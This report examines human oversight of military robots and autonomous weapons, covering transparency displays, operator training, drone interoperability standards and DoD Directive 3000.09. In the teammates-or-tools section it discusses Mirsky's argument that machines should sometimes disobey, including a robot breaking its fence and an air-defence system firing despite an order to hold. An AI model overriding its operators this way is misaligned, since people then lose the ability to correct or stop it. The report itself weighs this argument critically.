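### Displays that show the machine's reasoning

A Patriot icon gave the operator a conclusion without the reasons for it. Jessie Chen and colleagues at the US Army Research Laboratory proposed in 2014 that a machine's display should cover three levels:

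- **Level 1:** what the machine is trying to do, and its current plan.
- **Level 2:** why it chose that plan, including the constraints it took into account.
- **Level 3:** what it expects to happen, and how uncertain it is.

For a supply robot, level 1 might be "taking the northern track", level 2 "the bridge on the southern road is blocked", and level 3 "arrival in 40 minutes, but mud depth unknown". An operator who knows that engineers cleared the bridge an hour ago can correct the plan straight away.

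Joseph Mercado, Chen and colleagues tested the idea in an experiment published in 2016. Participants managed a mixed group of uncrewed vehicles with help from software that recommended plans. Sometimes the software's first choice was wrong because it did not account for something the participant knew. The display showed level 1 alone, levels 1 and 2, or all three. When it showed more levels, participants were better at accepting good plans and rejecting bad ones. They also trusted the software more, and neither their workload nor their response time increased.

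This is encouraging because trust and accuracy rose together. If people had simply become more trusting, they would have accepted more of the bad plans. But the participants had time to read, and a crew with 10 seconds may not. Also, a display can show only the uncertainty that the software has estimated. In the F/A-18 case, level 3 might have shown a confident prediction of where a non-existent missile would land. Level 2 might have been more useful if it had shown that the only evidence for the track came from a single radar.

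Displays are also much easier to change early. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a policy report on AI weapons, argues that the conditions for meaningful oversight are mostly fixed by the time a system reaches the field, and calls for certification before the government awards a contract. Experience with Patriot supports this argument. Hawley complains that serious testing with users comes so late in US weapons programmes that there is rarely time or money to redesign anything.

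### Training people to expect failures

Seeing a machine fail during training may prepare operators better than being told that it can. In an experiment published by Bahner, Hüper and Manzey in 2008, 24 people ran a simulated process plant with software that diagnosed faults. Those who had met a few wrong diagnoses during training later checked the software's advice more thoroughly than those who had only been warned. None of the 18 experiments in the 2014 meta-analysis used this kind of training, so its results may overstate the problem for crews who have had it.

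Such training can't cover every case. Hawley reports that Patriot crews struggled most when a test departed from the script, and that simulators are worst at preparing people for extreme situations, where simulators are needed most. Learning a fixed list of past failures can become another drill. In recommendations that Hawley quotes, the Defense Science Board task force called for confusing scenarios with surprises that crews hadn't been briefed on.

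Loss of skill needs a separate remedy, because an operator who rightly distrusts a machine may still be unable to do its job. A supply-robot driver who has not steered through rubble for six months may recognise at once that the software has failed, but roll the vehicle after taking control. Regular manual driving would maintain the skill, though deliveries on those runs would be slower. A force that counts the hours saved by automation should subtract the hours of practice operators need to stay able to take over.

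General experience with AI also affects how much people rely on it. In an experiment Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn published in 2024, 9,000 adults in nine countries had to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones in pictures, and could change their answers after seeing advice from a human analyst or an AI system. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to reject its advice. Those with a little experience were the most likely to over-rely on it, and this bias levelled off among those who knew most about AI.

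If this holds for soldiers, a short introductory course could do harm by making wary people overconfident. The experiment can't show whether training has that effect, because the researchers trained no one and only compared people who already differed in experience. The participants were also members of the public with no lives at stake. Patriot's crews knew their own system far better than most of these participants knew AI, but little of what they had learned was about its mistakes.

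### Teammates or tools

In 2021 the US Air Force Research Laboratory asked the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, to study how people and AI could work together in the armed forces. Their 2022 report, *Human-AI Teaming*, treats people and AI as a team, with people in charge. *Improving the State of the Art for Training Human-AI Teams* (McCarthy, Asiala and colleagues, 2023) lists trust, transparency, bias and training among the report's nine research areas. McCarthy's group, who work at a defence contractor, go further than the report and assume that machines will eventually work as peers and "not merely tools".

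Supporters say teamwork describes what the machine must be able to do. Van Diggelen, Barnhoorn and colleagues (2019), at the Dutch research organisation TNO, write that team members need shared beliefs about the situation and must be able to predict and redirect one another. They present this as a way to keep meaningful human control over machines that work unattended for long periods. In their mine-hunting example, a ship's crew can rarely reach its underwater vehicles, so the two sides need agreements beforehand about what the vehicles will do when something unexpected happens.

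Critics object that calling machines teammates overstates what they can do. Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist, argues in *Human-Centered AI* (2022) for powerful tools that people control and take responsibility for. Victoria Groom and Clifford Nass argued in 2007 that robots lack the humanlike understanding and sense of self that trust between teammates depends on. Jamieson and Skraaning welcome teamwork as one idea among several, but warn that focusing on any single idea narrows the choices designers consider.

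Much of this dispute is about words. A robot that reports its plans, warns of problems and obeys new instructions would meet both Shneiderman's standard for a good tool and TNO's for a good teammate. The more substantive disagreement is over whether a machine may refuse an order. Mirsky (2025) argues in *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* that it sometimes should, as a guide dog refuses to lead its handler into traffic. Few advocates of tools would object to a supply robot that refused to drive into a ravine. But Mirsky also imagines a warehouse robot that breaks through its fence to carry explosives away from a fire. A person can usually reconsider after a robot refuses to act, but may not be able to after it acts against a limit. An air-defence system would show the first kind of disobedience by declining to fire on a doubtful target, and the second by firing despite an order to hold.

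The available evidence on this is only indirect. In 2024, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone pooled 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse on average than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. The losses were concentrated in decision tasks, where people have to judge when to overrule the machine. Pairing a person with a machine therefore does not by itself produce a good team. The results don't show that the teammate idea causes the losses, because most of the experiments gave people advice from a system with few of the abilities TNO describes. A direct test would give crews the same software and controls, describe the software to half of them as a teammate and to the other half as a tool, and count how often each group caught the software's mistakes.

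## Sharing and controlling robots across services and allies

A crew can train with its own robot for months, but in a coalition the nearest robot may belong to another service or country. A crew that has never used that robot may need to see its images or fly it. This requires interoperability, the ability of systems from different makers, services or countries to exchange usable information and transfer control.

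Without shared standards, engineers have to build every connection separately. Wilhelm (2023), in *PEO USC Science and Technology Directorate Portfolio and UMAA Overview*, writes that the US Navy was developing a separate solution for each combination of vehicle, mission, payload and control system. For a single mission, five vehicles, four payloads and three control systems make 60 combinations. With a common interface, engineers would need at most 12 adapters, one for each product.

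### Taking over an ally's drone

Suppose a brigade from one NATO country is flying a reconnaissance drone, and an allied brigade 40 kilometres ahead wants to take control of it to look behind a ridge. The handover can fail at any of five layers: the radio link, the message format, the meaning of commands, the autonomy software and the authority to command.

Before they can control the drone, the borrowers need a ground terminal that uses the same frequencies and type of signal as the terminal in the aircraft and has matching encryption keys. The owners may refuse to share keys that also protect their other aircraft.

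Once a signal arrives, the borrowers' control station has to read it. A status message might give the drone's position, fuel and camera angle in a fixed order. A station programmed for a different order may reject the message or, worse, display the fuel reading under the wrong label.

A message that the station reads correctly can still mean different things to the two sides. If the borrowers order the drone to fly at 500 metres, they may mean above the ground, while the drone measures height from sea level. It would then clear a 450-metre ridge by 50 metres instead of 500, and would crash into a 520-metre ridge.

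The drone may also lack the software to carry out an order such as "search this valley" if it can only follow waypoints. Unfamiliar behaviour is another danger. If the borrowers are used to drones that circle when they lose their link, but this one flies straight home, it could cross the path of their own artillery shells.

Authority to control a borrowed robot depends on an agreement between people. Software can accept a control request from the borrowing unit's station, but that shows only that the station had the right credentials. The owning unit's commander must also have agreed, and both crews must know who has control at each moment. If each crew thinks the other is flying the aircraft, nobody responds to a low-fuel warning.

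A failed radio link is obvious, and the owners keep control of the drone. Confusion about height or command may go unnoticed until the aircraft is close to a ridge. A demonstration that ends once two systems have connected therefore doesn't test for the more dangerous failures.

### STANAG 4586 and its five levels

A STANAG is a NATO standardisation agreement, which member countries ratify and then apply to the equipment they buy. According to Defense Update's *STANAG 4586*, NATO ratified this one, for drone control systems, in 2002. NATO's draft third edition sets out how a control station should exchange messages with different drones and with command networks. An order from the borrowing brigade would pass through four steps:

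1. The operator enters a new course on the brigade's usual control station.
2. The station turns the order into one of the standard's common messages.
3. A "vehicle specific module" translates the message into the drone's own format.
4. The drone carries out the order, and the module translates its status reports back.

The drone's maker usually supplies the module, which can run on the ground or aboard the aircraft. If it runs on the ground, engineers may have to install and check it in every control station each time a new type of drone joins the fleet. A drone that uses the common messages directly and has a compatible radio needs no module.

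The standard defines five levels of interoperability:

| Level | What an outside unit can do | What this means for the borrowing brigade |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Receive sensor data indirectly | The owners' headquarters forwards the video |
| 2 | Receive sensor data directly from the drone | The brigade's own receiver picks up the video |
| 3 | Control and monitor the payload | The brigade points the camera |
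| 4 | Control and monitor the aircraft, except for launch and recovery | The brigade flies the drone over the ridge |
| 5 | Control and monitor launch and recovery | The brigade launches or lands the drone |

These levels measure how much control outsiders get, not how autonomous the machine is. A drone flown by joystick can reach level 5 if an ally can launch and land it, while one that plans its whole mission may offer only level 1 if its owners just forward its video.

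Whether "level 4" includes control of the camera depends on which document a contract follows. In the 1999 NATO briefing slide in the Federation of American Scientists' *Interoperability Levels*, each level from 3 up includes the one below. The draft third edition of the standard makes the levels independent, so a unit could fly the aircraft at level 4 without controlling the camera, which is level 3. But NATO's guide to implementing the standard describes level 5 as level 4 plus launch and recovery.

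A level can also apply to one payload but not another, or allow monitoring without control. Two drones can both offer level 2 but send their images in different formats, so a station that displays one drone's images may not be able to display the other's.

According to the draft, compliance "enables, but does not achieve full interoperability", and NATO's *Standard Interfaces of Unmanned Aircraft (UA) Control System (UCS)* (2017) repeats the warning. Of the five layers, the standard mainly covers message format and the meaning of commands. It requires compatible radio terminals from level 2 upwards, but the draft refers users who need encryption to separate work. The standard includes some messages about autonomy, but these can't give a drone an ability it lacks.

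The standard largely doesn't cover who has authority over a drone. Levels 3 to 5 assume that the countries have already agreed how a unit other than the owner will operate it. The standard doesn't set a skill level for that unit's operators or require control stations to have identical displays. Countries can also adopt only part of the standard. NATO expected that air-safety rules would require certification when one country's drone is used with another's control station, and that regulators could approve the most likely pairs in advance.

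### Each service has its own standards

The American services have also written standards for their own robots. By Wilhelm's account, the Pentagon chartered a working group on a joint architecture for ground robots in 1997 and broadened it in 2002 into the Joint Architecture for Unmanned Systems (JAUS). The engineering body SAE took it over in 2004. The US Army's interoperability profiles for ground robots build on JAUS. A profile specifies which of the standard's messages a robot must support, because two robots could both comply with a large standard while implementing different parts of it. It also adds requirements for things like radios and payload connections.

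The Navy's Unmanned Maritime Autonomy Architecture (UMAA) is a reference architecture, a published template of software parts and interfaces that different suppliers build to. Seapower (2019) reports that a Navy programme office set up a team in 2018 to develop it for surface and underwater vehicles. UMAA standardises the connections between programs aboard the vehicle. For example, a navigation program publishes the vessel's position on a shared channel, and any program that needs the position subscribes to that channel. A small firm could then supply a collision-avoidance program without building a whole control system.

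Wilhelm stresses that UMAA is not "plug and play". Programs that comply with it still need more engineering to work together fully, and UMAA supplies no software except examples. It also applies only to systems on board the vehicle, because a separate project covers the operator's controls. A UMAA boat could therefore accept new navigation software but still be impossible for an ally to steer. MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government, calls UMAA both a solution and a challenge, because making commercial vehicles comply could add substantial costs.

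The Air Force standardises two other kinds of connection. Its Universal Command and Control Interface covers the messages that systems exchange, according to *Without a Standard for Autonomy, the U.S. Military Will Get Lost* (Yamada and Schaefer, 2025). Its Autonomy Government Reference Architecture (A-GRA) covers a connection inside the aircraft.

| Standard | What it connects | What it leaves open |
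|---|---|---|
| STANAG 4586 | A control station with drones and command networks | Operators' skill, and who may take command |
| Army ground-robot profiles | A ground robot with its controller and payloads | How well the robot drives |
| UMAA | Programs aboard a boat or underwater vehicle | The operator's controls |
| Universal Command and Control Interface | Systems that exchange commands and reports | How each system carries out a command |
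| A-GRA | An aircraft's flight software with its mission software | How well the mission software performs |

Some of these standards can be used together, since an aircraft could use A-GRA internally and STANAG 4586 to communicate with a ground station. But complying with one does not guarantee compliance with another, and a supplier that sells to three services may have to pay for all the adaptations.

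### Different firms' software on the same aircraft

A-GRA divides an uncrewed aircraft's software into flight autonomy, which keeps the aircraft flying safely, and mission autonomy, which determines how to carry out instructions from a human pilot. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *CCA's AI Pilots Step into the Spotlight* explains that a standard interface connects the two, so a firm can update the mission software without touching the safety-critical flight software. A consortium that includes the Air Force developed the architecture and a software kit for mission-autonomy firms, according to Mobility Engineering Technology's *Air Force Validates Software Architecture for Collaborative Combat Aircraft Program*. The aircraft makers are responsible for integrating the software.

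The main tests have used two prototypes of Collaborative Combat Aircraft, uncrewed jets that the U.S. Air Force wants to fly alongside crewed fighters. The Air Force's *Air Force validates open architecture, expands Collaborative Combat Aircraft ecosystem* announced in February 2026 that each prototype had been paired with an outside firm's mission software. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Anduril CCA Switches AI Pilots Midflight* describes a midflight software switch later that month, and Open Arsenal's *Autonomy Government Reference Architecture (A-GRA)* summarises a similar test on a third aircraft.

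| Aircraft | Mission software | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| General Atomics YFQ-42A | Sidekick, from Collins Aerospace | The aircraft carried out a ground operator's commands for over four hours |
| Anduril YFQ-44A | Hivemind, from Shield AI, then Anduril's own Lattice | The aircraft switched programs without landing, and both flew the same test points |
| Northrop Grumman Talon IQ | Hivemind, then Northrop's own Prism | Hivemind flew patrol and target-engagement manoeuvres before the aircraft switched back |

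Switching programs in flight is good evidence that the interface works. Running Hivemind is stronger evidence than running Anduril's or Northrop's own software, because each company knows its own aircraft and could fit its software to them without a common standard.

The flights provide much less evidence of how good the software is. Colonel Timothy Helfrich, who oversees fighter purchases, said that Sidekick and Hivemind had performed as expected. Lieutenant Colonel Matthew Jensen, whose unit is working out how to use the aircraft, compared them to student pilots who must first show that they can stay in their assigned airspace and avoid other aircraft.

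The firms have not publicly reported flying every pairing of autonomy software and prototype aircraft. Ben Bradley of Shield AI said that Hivemind flies the General Atomics prototype in simulation because there was no time to flight-test the software on both prototypes. He said that adapting Hivemind to a new aircraft takes only weeks. Open Arsenal describes moving software between platforms in hours, which may be realistic once engineers have adapted the software to each platform.

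With A-GRA, flight software needs less retesting after an update, but the mission software still needs testing because a faulty update could send the aircraft to the wrong place even if it remains safe to fly.

In June 2026, the Air Force put six firms into a pool of mission-software suppliers and required them to keep complying with A-GRA. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force advances future of air superiority with CCA contracts* says the service plans to choose a primary supplier for the first batch of aircraft by summer 2027. Anduril and General Atomics are in the pool and also make the aircraft, so either might have to integrate a rival's software. The Air Force will need to check that they integrate it as carefully as their own.

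A-GRA would help the borrowing brigade only indirectly, by letting the drone's owners load mission software that both countries had trained with. The brigade would still need a compatible radio and permission to give the drone orders.

### What allied trials have measured

American and British defence laboratories signed a four-year agreement on autonomy and AI in December 2020 and had demonstrated machine-learning software together by October 2021, according to The Watch's *Air Force, U.K. demonstrate machine-learning collaboration*. At a trial in England in April 2023, Australia, Britain and the United States, the members of the AUKUS security partnership, used AI-equipped drones and ground vehicles together to find and track military targets. The British Ministry of Defence announced that the three countries had exchanged AI models and retrained some of them in flight.

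Exchanging models tests the autonomy-software layer, which STANAG 4586 barely covers. The ministry's announcement gave no detection or error rates, so it is evidence that the exchange was possible, but not that it improved results. A second AUKUS trial, in Australia later that year, exposed robotic ground vehicles to electronic attack, which is closer to the conditions in which allies would need to share robots.

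NATO navies experiment with uncrewed vessels at REPMUS, an annual exercise off Portugal. Wilhelm's office assigned about ten extra reservists to the exercise. It also manages STANAG 4817, a newer NATO standard for controlling several kinds of uncrewed systems. Counts of vessels and countries at such exercises are a poor measure of interoperability. It would be more useful to know how many attempts to hand a vessel from one navy to another succeeded, how long they took, and which layer caused the failures.

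More detailed figures are available for DASH, a series of US Air Force experiments with software that helps commanders plan battles. In the third round, in September 2025, American, British and Canadian operators worked with seven development teams on a simulated battle. Henley (2026), in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, reports these results:

| Measure | People using traditional methods | Planning software |
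|---|---|---|
| Time to produce courses of action | About 19 minutes | Under 1 minute |
| Share of plans that were viable and tactically valid | 48% | 97% for the best software |

The gap in quality is probably smaller than it looks, because the table compares the best software with typical human performance. The timings are also rough. The Air Force says the software was up to 90 percent faster, but cutting 19 minutes by 90 percent leaves 1.9 minutes, not less than one. Two minutes would still be a large improvement. One American operator called some of the plans "about 80% solutions" that gave people a good starting point.

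The simulation could not fully include weather, so staff added closed airfields and delays by hand. Shephard Media's *US Air Force DASH 2 experiment compares AI and human judgement* reports that in the previous round, the software made recommendations in under 10 seconds and produced 30 times as many options as teams of people alone. That many options help a commander only if the software also ranks them well.

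DASH tested planning, so nobody had to take over another country's robot. A shared planner could help a coalition decide whose drone to send, but it would not make the drone's radio compatible. The organisers also kept the security classification low so that allies could take part. That was sensible for an experiment, but it left out a serious obstacle in real operations, where one country may keep a bomber's route or a jammer's range secret from its allies.

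### Delta, which grew from soldiers' needs

Ukraine got its battlefield software, Delta, working before connecting it to allied systems. Delta began in 2016 as a digital map that volunteers made for soldiers in the Donbas. According to CSIS, developers then added functions as the war required them, including live video, secure messaging, identification of friendly forces and tools to keep drones out of each other's way. Delta takes in data from drones, satellites, acoustic sensors and civilian reports. Its links to NATO standards, the military data network Link 16 and Poland's TOPAZ artillery system came later.

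Ukraine uses around 400 types of drone, and replacing their control systems with a single design would be an enormous job. Delta can help units coordinate these drones using the existing control systems. A brigade that needs to see behind a ridge can watch another brigade's drone video through Delta while the original pilot keeps flying. This is roughly level 1 on NATO's scale. It is enough for many purposes and avoids most of the difficulties of handing over control.

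Army Secretary Dan Driscoll told US senators that Delta joins "every single drone, every sensor, and every shooting platform" in one network. CSIS contrasts this with the United States, where the Marine Corps, Navy, Air Force and Army each have their own integration projects, and drone makers sell coordination software for their own products. In May 2026, the Army brought manufacturers to Fort Carson for Operation Jailbreak, where they tried to connect their systems through open interfaces.

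Delta's wide use during a war is strong evidence that people find it useful, but weaker evidence that the same method would work for a coalition. Ukraine built Delta largely from scratch, for forces under one government and facing the same enemy. The Pentagon has older systems that it can't simply abandon, and NATO has many governments. They could most easily copy the order of work, in which developers solved an immediate problem for soldiers before connecting the result to older networks.

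### The case for one common layer

Yamada and Schaefer want the Pentagon to agree on one layer and use it everywhere. They warn that the American services are developing separate approaches for air, sea and land, and that their systems might be unable to communicate in a crisis over Taiwan. They also argue that if each service requires a different standard, suppliers will adapt their products to smaller markets and improve them more slowly. With one shared layer, firms could still compete on everything above and below it.

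Yamada and Schaefer use two models: the internet, which standardised how data travels, and USB, which let people connect a printer without opening their computers to install a port. Yamada is an executive at the consultancy Booz Allen and Schaefer at Shield AI, and they acknowledge a commercial interest in selling autonomy to the Pentagon. Shield AI in particular would benefit, because a common interface would make it cheaper to put its Hivemind software on other firms' aircraft.

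The economic argument is sound, but the comparisons make the task look easier than it is. Internet transport protocols deliver data without defining what it means, and a computer with a USB port still needs software to operate the printer. Yamada and Schaefer propose standardising autonomy messages and tasking, where the main difficulty is defining what the messages mean. An order to "hold position" could mean hovering for a helicopter, circling for a fixed-wing aircraft and dropping anchor for a boat. Even for maritime vehicles, Wilhelm's examples of UMAA services include separate controls for hovering, drifting, keeping station and following a racetrack pattern.

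Settling a standard early can also make new abilities the hardest ones for allies to share. The draft of STANAG 4586 covers cameras, radar, communications relays and stores such as weapons, and NATO has to update it for other payloads. Manufacturers can use their own messages for functions that the common set of messages lacks, but another country's control station may then need extra software to use those functions.

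Frequent changes to a standard also cause problems, because suppliers must keep revising their products. In 2021 the Navy scheduled UMAA releases every four months, so nine versions could have come out while a vehicle was in development for three years. By 2022 the Navy was strictly limiting changes that would break existing software. This spares suppliers some rework but makes early mistakes in the standard harder to fix. The public version of UMAA also lags behind the one for the US government and its contractors, so a firm in an allied country may be building to an older version.

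A narrower common layer would be easier to defend. Position, time, battery charge, faults, who has control and the command to stop are likely to matter on almost any future robot, so the services could standardize those messages early. They could keep messages for complex tasks, such as searching a valley, in numbered versions until they have more experience. This would give allies less than Yamada and Schaefer want, but it would address some of the most dangerous misunderstandings in a handover.

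### When national rules block a working system

Even if the borrowing brigade's radio, messages and software all work with the drone, the owners' government may have approved it only for surveillance. If the borrowers use its camera to aim their artillery, that government may consider itself a participant in the strike, even though the drone is unarmed. The control software can't enforce such a limit by itself, because the same video can help a unit draw a map or aim a gun.

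Armed drones are harder to share. One country might let software choose among targets in an area, while its ally requires a person to approve each one. The ally can still use the drone if the operator can switch off automatic target selection separately, but may have to refuse it if the maker has built that function into the software that tracks targets.

CSIS warns that allies may also refuse a particular company's product for reasons unrelated to its military value, and gives this as one reason for the US military to own its coordination software. But US military ownership might not reassure an ally that worries that Washington could cut off its access or read its data.

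Because NATO's draft sets a separate level of control for each function, the owners could let the borrowers control the camera but not the aircraft, or let them monitor both and control neither. For each function, the two countries would have to agree who may use it, where and for what purpose, and who is responsible for an accident. Lawyers and ministers may need weeks to settle this, and a small drone may have fuel for only a few hours, so the countries have to reach an agreement before the drone takes off.

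## Rules on when a machine may use force

An army that lends an armed drone can pass on only the permissions its own government has granted. The Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) contains the main rules for American forces on weapons that choose targets. Deputy Defense Secretary Ashton Carter issued the first version in 2012. Writing in *Noteworthy*, Scharre (2023), who led the group that drafted the original, calls the January 2023 revision the first major update.

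The directive sets conditions for designing, buying, testing and using weapons that can attack without a person's approval. News reports often describe it as a ban on such weapons, but the Congressional Research Service points out that it does not prohibit them. The directive does not apply to cyber tools, mines, unguided munitions, munitions that an operator steers by hand, or unarmed vehicles such as supply robots, however autonomously they drive.

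### Who selects the target

The directive sorts weapons by what the operator does:

| Category | The operator's part | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous | Selects each target, or a specific group of targets | A loitering munition that dives only on a target its crew approved |
| Operator-supervised autonomous | Can step in and stop an engagement | A Patriot battery in automatic mode |
| Autonomous, without supervision | Activates the weapon | A loitering munition with no radio that dives on the first tank it finds |

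Formally, the supervised weapons are a subset of the autonomous ones, because both can select and engage targets once someone has activated them.

These categories depend little on how advanced a weapon is. In a semi-autonomous weapon, software may find, track and identify possible targets, rank the ones an operator has selected, time the shot and steer the weapon to impact. A missile that does all this with the latest image recognition is still semi-autonomous if a person chose the ship it hits. A crude gun that fires at anything that moves is autonomous because no person chooses its targets.

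Whether a munition is semi-autonomous or autonomous under the directive depends largely on what counts as a specific group of targets. A particular formation of enemy tanks counts, but a particular model of tank does not. A munition is therefore semi-autonomous if its crew sends it against a tank column at a bridge, and autonomous if the crew sends it to destroy any tank of a certain model in a valley, even though the hardware and software may be identical.

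A weapon's category also depends on how people intend to use it. "Fire and forget" missiles, which home in on a target after launch, count as semi-autonomous if crews use tactics that maximise the chance that only the chosen target is in view when the missile's seeker switches on, though the missile can still hit something else.

### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

In all three categories, a weapon's design must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" about using force. The directive's glossary does not define the phrase. According to the Congressional Research Service, a US government paper from 2018 described "appropriate" as a flexible term whose meaning can differ between weapons, kinds of warfare and even functions of the same weapon. Human judgment can consist of deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon, and does not require manual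 control.

Suppose a commander sends a munition into an empty valley for 20 minutes to attack tanks. The commander may have exercised enough judgement even though nobody sees a tank before the munition hits it. The same order over a town, where a bus might resemble a target, would be much harder to defend.

This flexibility suits a military that wants to give machines more freedom gradually, since the amount of human involvement can change with the evidence. It also means two officials can disagree about the same weapon, and the directive contains no test to settle the matter. Some other requirements are firmer. A weapon must finish its engagements within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or get further input from an operator. Its controls must make clear which actions the operator performs and which the machine does.

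Officials sometimes describe the policy as stricter than it is. A Defense Department official told NOTUS that, under the directive, a human operator "has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities" (*The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*). That is hard to reconcile with the directive, which defines weapons that need no further intervention once activated and sets out a process for approving them. The official may have meant only that a person always decides to activate the weapon.

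### Three weapons on the flowchart

Most autonomous weapons need approval from senior officials, in addition to the ordinary legal checks and tests. The 2023 directive includes a flowchart of four questions for working out which weapons need this approval. If the answer to any of them is yes, the weapon can skip the senior review.

The table applies the questions to three weapons as if each were new. The supply robot carries an anti-drone gun that chooses its own targets, but a supervisor can stop it.

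| Question | Patriot in automatic mode | Supply robot with an anti-drone gun | Loitering munition with no radio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does an earlier approval cover it, or will it work only as a semi-autonomous weapon? | No | No | No |
| Does it defend a crewed site or vehicle against equipment, under supervision, in an urgent or massed attack? | Yes | No | No |
| Does it defend an uncrewed vehicle against equipment, under supervision? | Not needed | Yes | No |
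| Does it use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against equipment? | Not needed | Not needed | No |
| **Result** | No senior review | No senior review | Senior review |

Patriot would be exempt from the review, even though it killed three allied aircrew in 2003. The exemption exists for speed, but it assumes that a supervisor can stop an engagement before it does unacceptable damage, and the Patriot crews in 2003 had little time or information to do so.

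The 2023 revision extended this exemption to networked defences whose weapons are away from the site they protect. Breaking Defense concludes that the supervisor may also be elsewhere, and that a weapon could keep firing if the network failed. The revised text requires a design that lets operators intervene, but does not state what should happen if they lose the link they need to do so.

A new exemption in the 2023 text lets an armed supply robot defend itself without the weapon going through the review. Zachary Kallenborn, a policy researcher at George Mason University, told Breaking Defense that "the word 'defending' is doing a ton of work". Almost any shot fired by a robot deep in enemy territory could be described as self-defence. Kallenborn imagined a robot dog that carries supplies, wanders near enemy tanks and opens fire. The exemption covers only fire at equipment, so a gun that fired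 at soldiers would need the review, but tanks count as equipment even though they have people inside.

The loitering munition qualifies for none of the exemptions, so it needs the review. If its makers added a radio and had its crew approve each target, it would count as semi-autonomous and avoid the review. A version that could switch between the two modes would still need the review, because the exemption covers only weapons with no autonomous mode. An American commander would need specific approval before letting a semi-autonomous weapon choose its own targets, even if its software had not changed.

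An exempt weapon still has to pass testing and a legal review, and it still has to allow appropriate human judgement.

### What the reviewers check

The senior review takes place twice, before formal development and again before fielding, and three officials must approve the weapon each time. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the second most senior US military officer, take part in both reviews. The third official is the under secretary for research in the first review and the under secretary for acquisition in the second.

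| Subject | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgement | The design allows it | Demonstrations have shown that the controls, training and tactics allow it |
| Risk to bystanders | The design and planned use account for people and objects that are not targets | Operators can use the weapon with care and within the law of war |
| Failures | The design makes them less likely and less harmful | Safeguards are in place, and someone is monitoring for changes in surroundings, data or use |
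| Testing | There is a plan for realistic tests, including enemy action | Tests have assessed performance, and shown that engineers can quickly reprogram the weapon |
| Law | Lawyers have completed a preliminary review | Lawyers have completed a full review |

The directive sets no numerical standard for reliability. Tests must meet a "sufficient" standard, given how much harm a mistaken attack could do. The glossary defines minimising failures as reducing mistaken attacks to "acceptable levels" while still accomplishing the mission. The under secretary for research must oversee work on minimum thresholds. Until those exist, officials could demand 99.9 percent reliability for a weapon, and their successors could accept 99 percent.

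"Fielding" covers any operational use of a system, including a prototype, regardless of how the service bought it. Michael Horowitz, who ran the responsible Pentagon office in 2023, told reporters that the directive does not cover early research, such as laboratory work and field experiments. The deputy defense secretary can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need.

Outsiders can't tell how strict the reviews are in practice. A spokesperson told Breaking Defense in 2019 that no weapon had yet needed a review. After the 2023 revision, officials would not tell DefenseScoop (2023) which weapons had been reviewed or when. Congress has since passed a law requiring the defense secretary to report to its defense committees every year until 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons, and to notify Congress of any waiver.

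### When a change reopens the review

An approval applies to a weapon as reviewers saw it. A modified version needs both reviews again if it differs substantially in any of five respects and so falls outside what they approved:

- the system's algorithms
- its missions
- the environments in which it will operate
- its targets
- the countermeasures its users expect from the enemy

Suppose reviewers approve a loitering munition for attacking tanks in open desert. Sending it into a town would change the environment, and adding artillery to its list would change the targets. Retraining its recognition program might change the algorithms enough to matter, but fixing the battery display would not. The old approval could also become inadequate without any change to the weapon, for example if the enemy starts covering buses with fake armour plates.

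This is close to permission by operating envelope, and it gives a staged programme a formal way to proceed. But a team that updates its software every month cannot go through two senior reviews each time, so it has a reason to seek a very broad approval at the start, which defeats the purpose of proceeding in stages. The directive also covers widening a weapon's use in much more detail than narrowing it. It requires monitoring and further tests when conditions change, but does not set a number of failures at which an approval lapses.

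The rules for semi-autonomous weapons are looser. Their makers can replace all of the recognition software without a senior review, as long as an operator still selects the targets. The makers have to test the change, but a crew that relies on the software's labels could end up approving very different targets than before.

### The revision that NSPM-11 ordered

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump issued in June, gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and required annual reviews after that. The deadline had passed by the end of September, but the Pentagon does not appear to have published a revision by early December, so the 2023 version is the latest public one. If there is an unpublished revision, Congress should know about it, because the law requires the defense secretary to notify the defense committees of any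 change within 30 days and explain the reasons.

The memorandum gives some idea of what a new text would contain. It attributes "undue bureaucracy" to earlier administrations and calls for removing unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment. It also requires AI systems to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action. It calls for the update to respect the chain of command. It does not include the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment", so the Pentagon could keep, define or replace it.

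Another clause is meant to stop suppliers from disabling AI that troops depend on. The Next Web's *Trump signs memo putting ‘most advanced AI’ into military hands* connects this clause to the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, which refused to let the military use its Claude models for autonomous weapons.

Yearly reviews would be much more frequent than the Pentagon requires. Horowitz attributed the timing of the 2023 revision to a Pentagon rule that directives must be revisited every ten years. A yearly cycle would let officials use new evidence from tests and from the war in Ukraine. It would also let them loosen the rules every year, and a programme that takes three years to develop a weapon could have to follow three versions of the rules.

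### What Congress has proposed

The directive is a Pentagon policy, so the Pentagon can rewrite it. In 2026, two committees proposed putting more of the rules into the annual defence authorisation bill.

The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft on June 10. Liang reports that it would write the existing review process into law and explain what human judgement requires. Weapons would have to let people supervise them, intervene or stop them, and take manual control in a failure. They would also have to record how they selected targets and give controllers enough data to monitor them. The draft would set up a database of failures and near misses, and forbid using autonomy or AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, but it also encourages the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of these technologies.

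*Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) credits Senator Mark Kelly with the provision on human responsibility for lethal force. The rest of the autonomy text largely follows a bill by Democratic senators Jack Reed and Chris Coons, and the committee's Republican majority accepted it.

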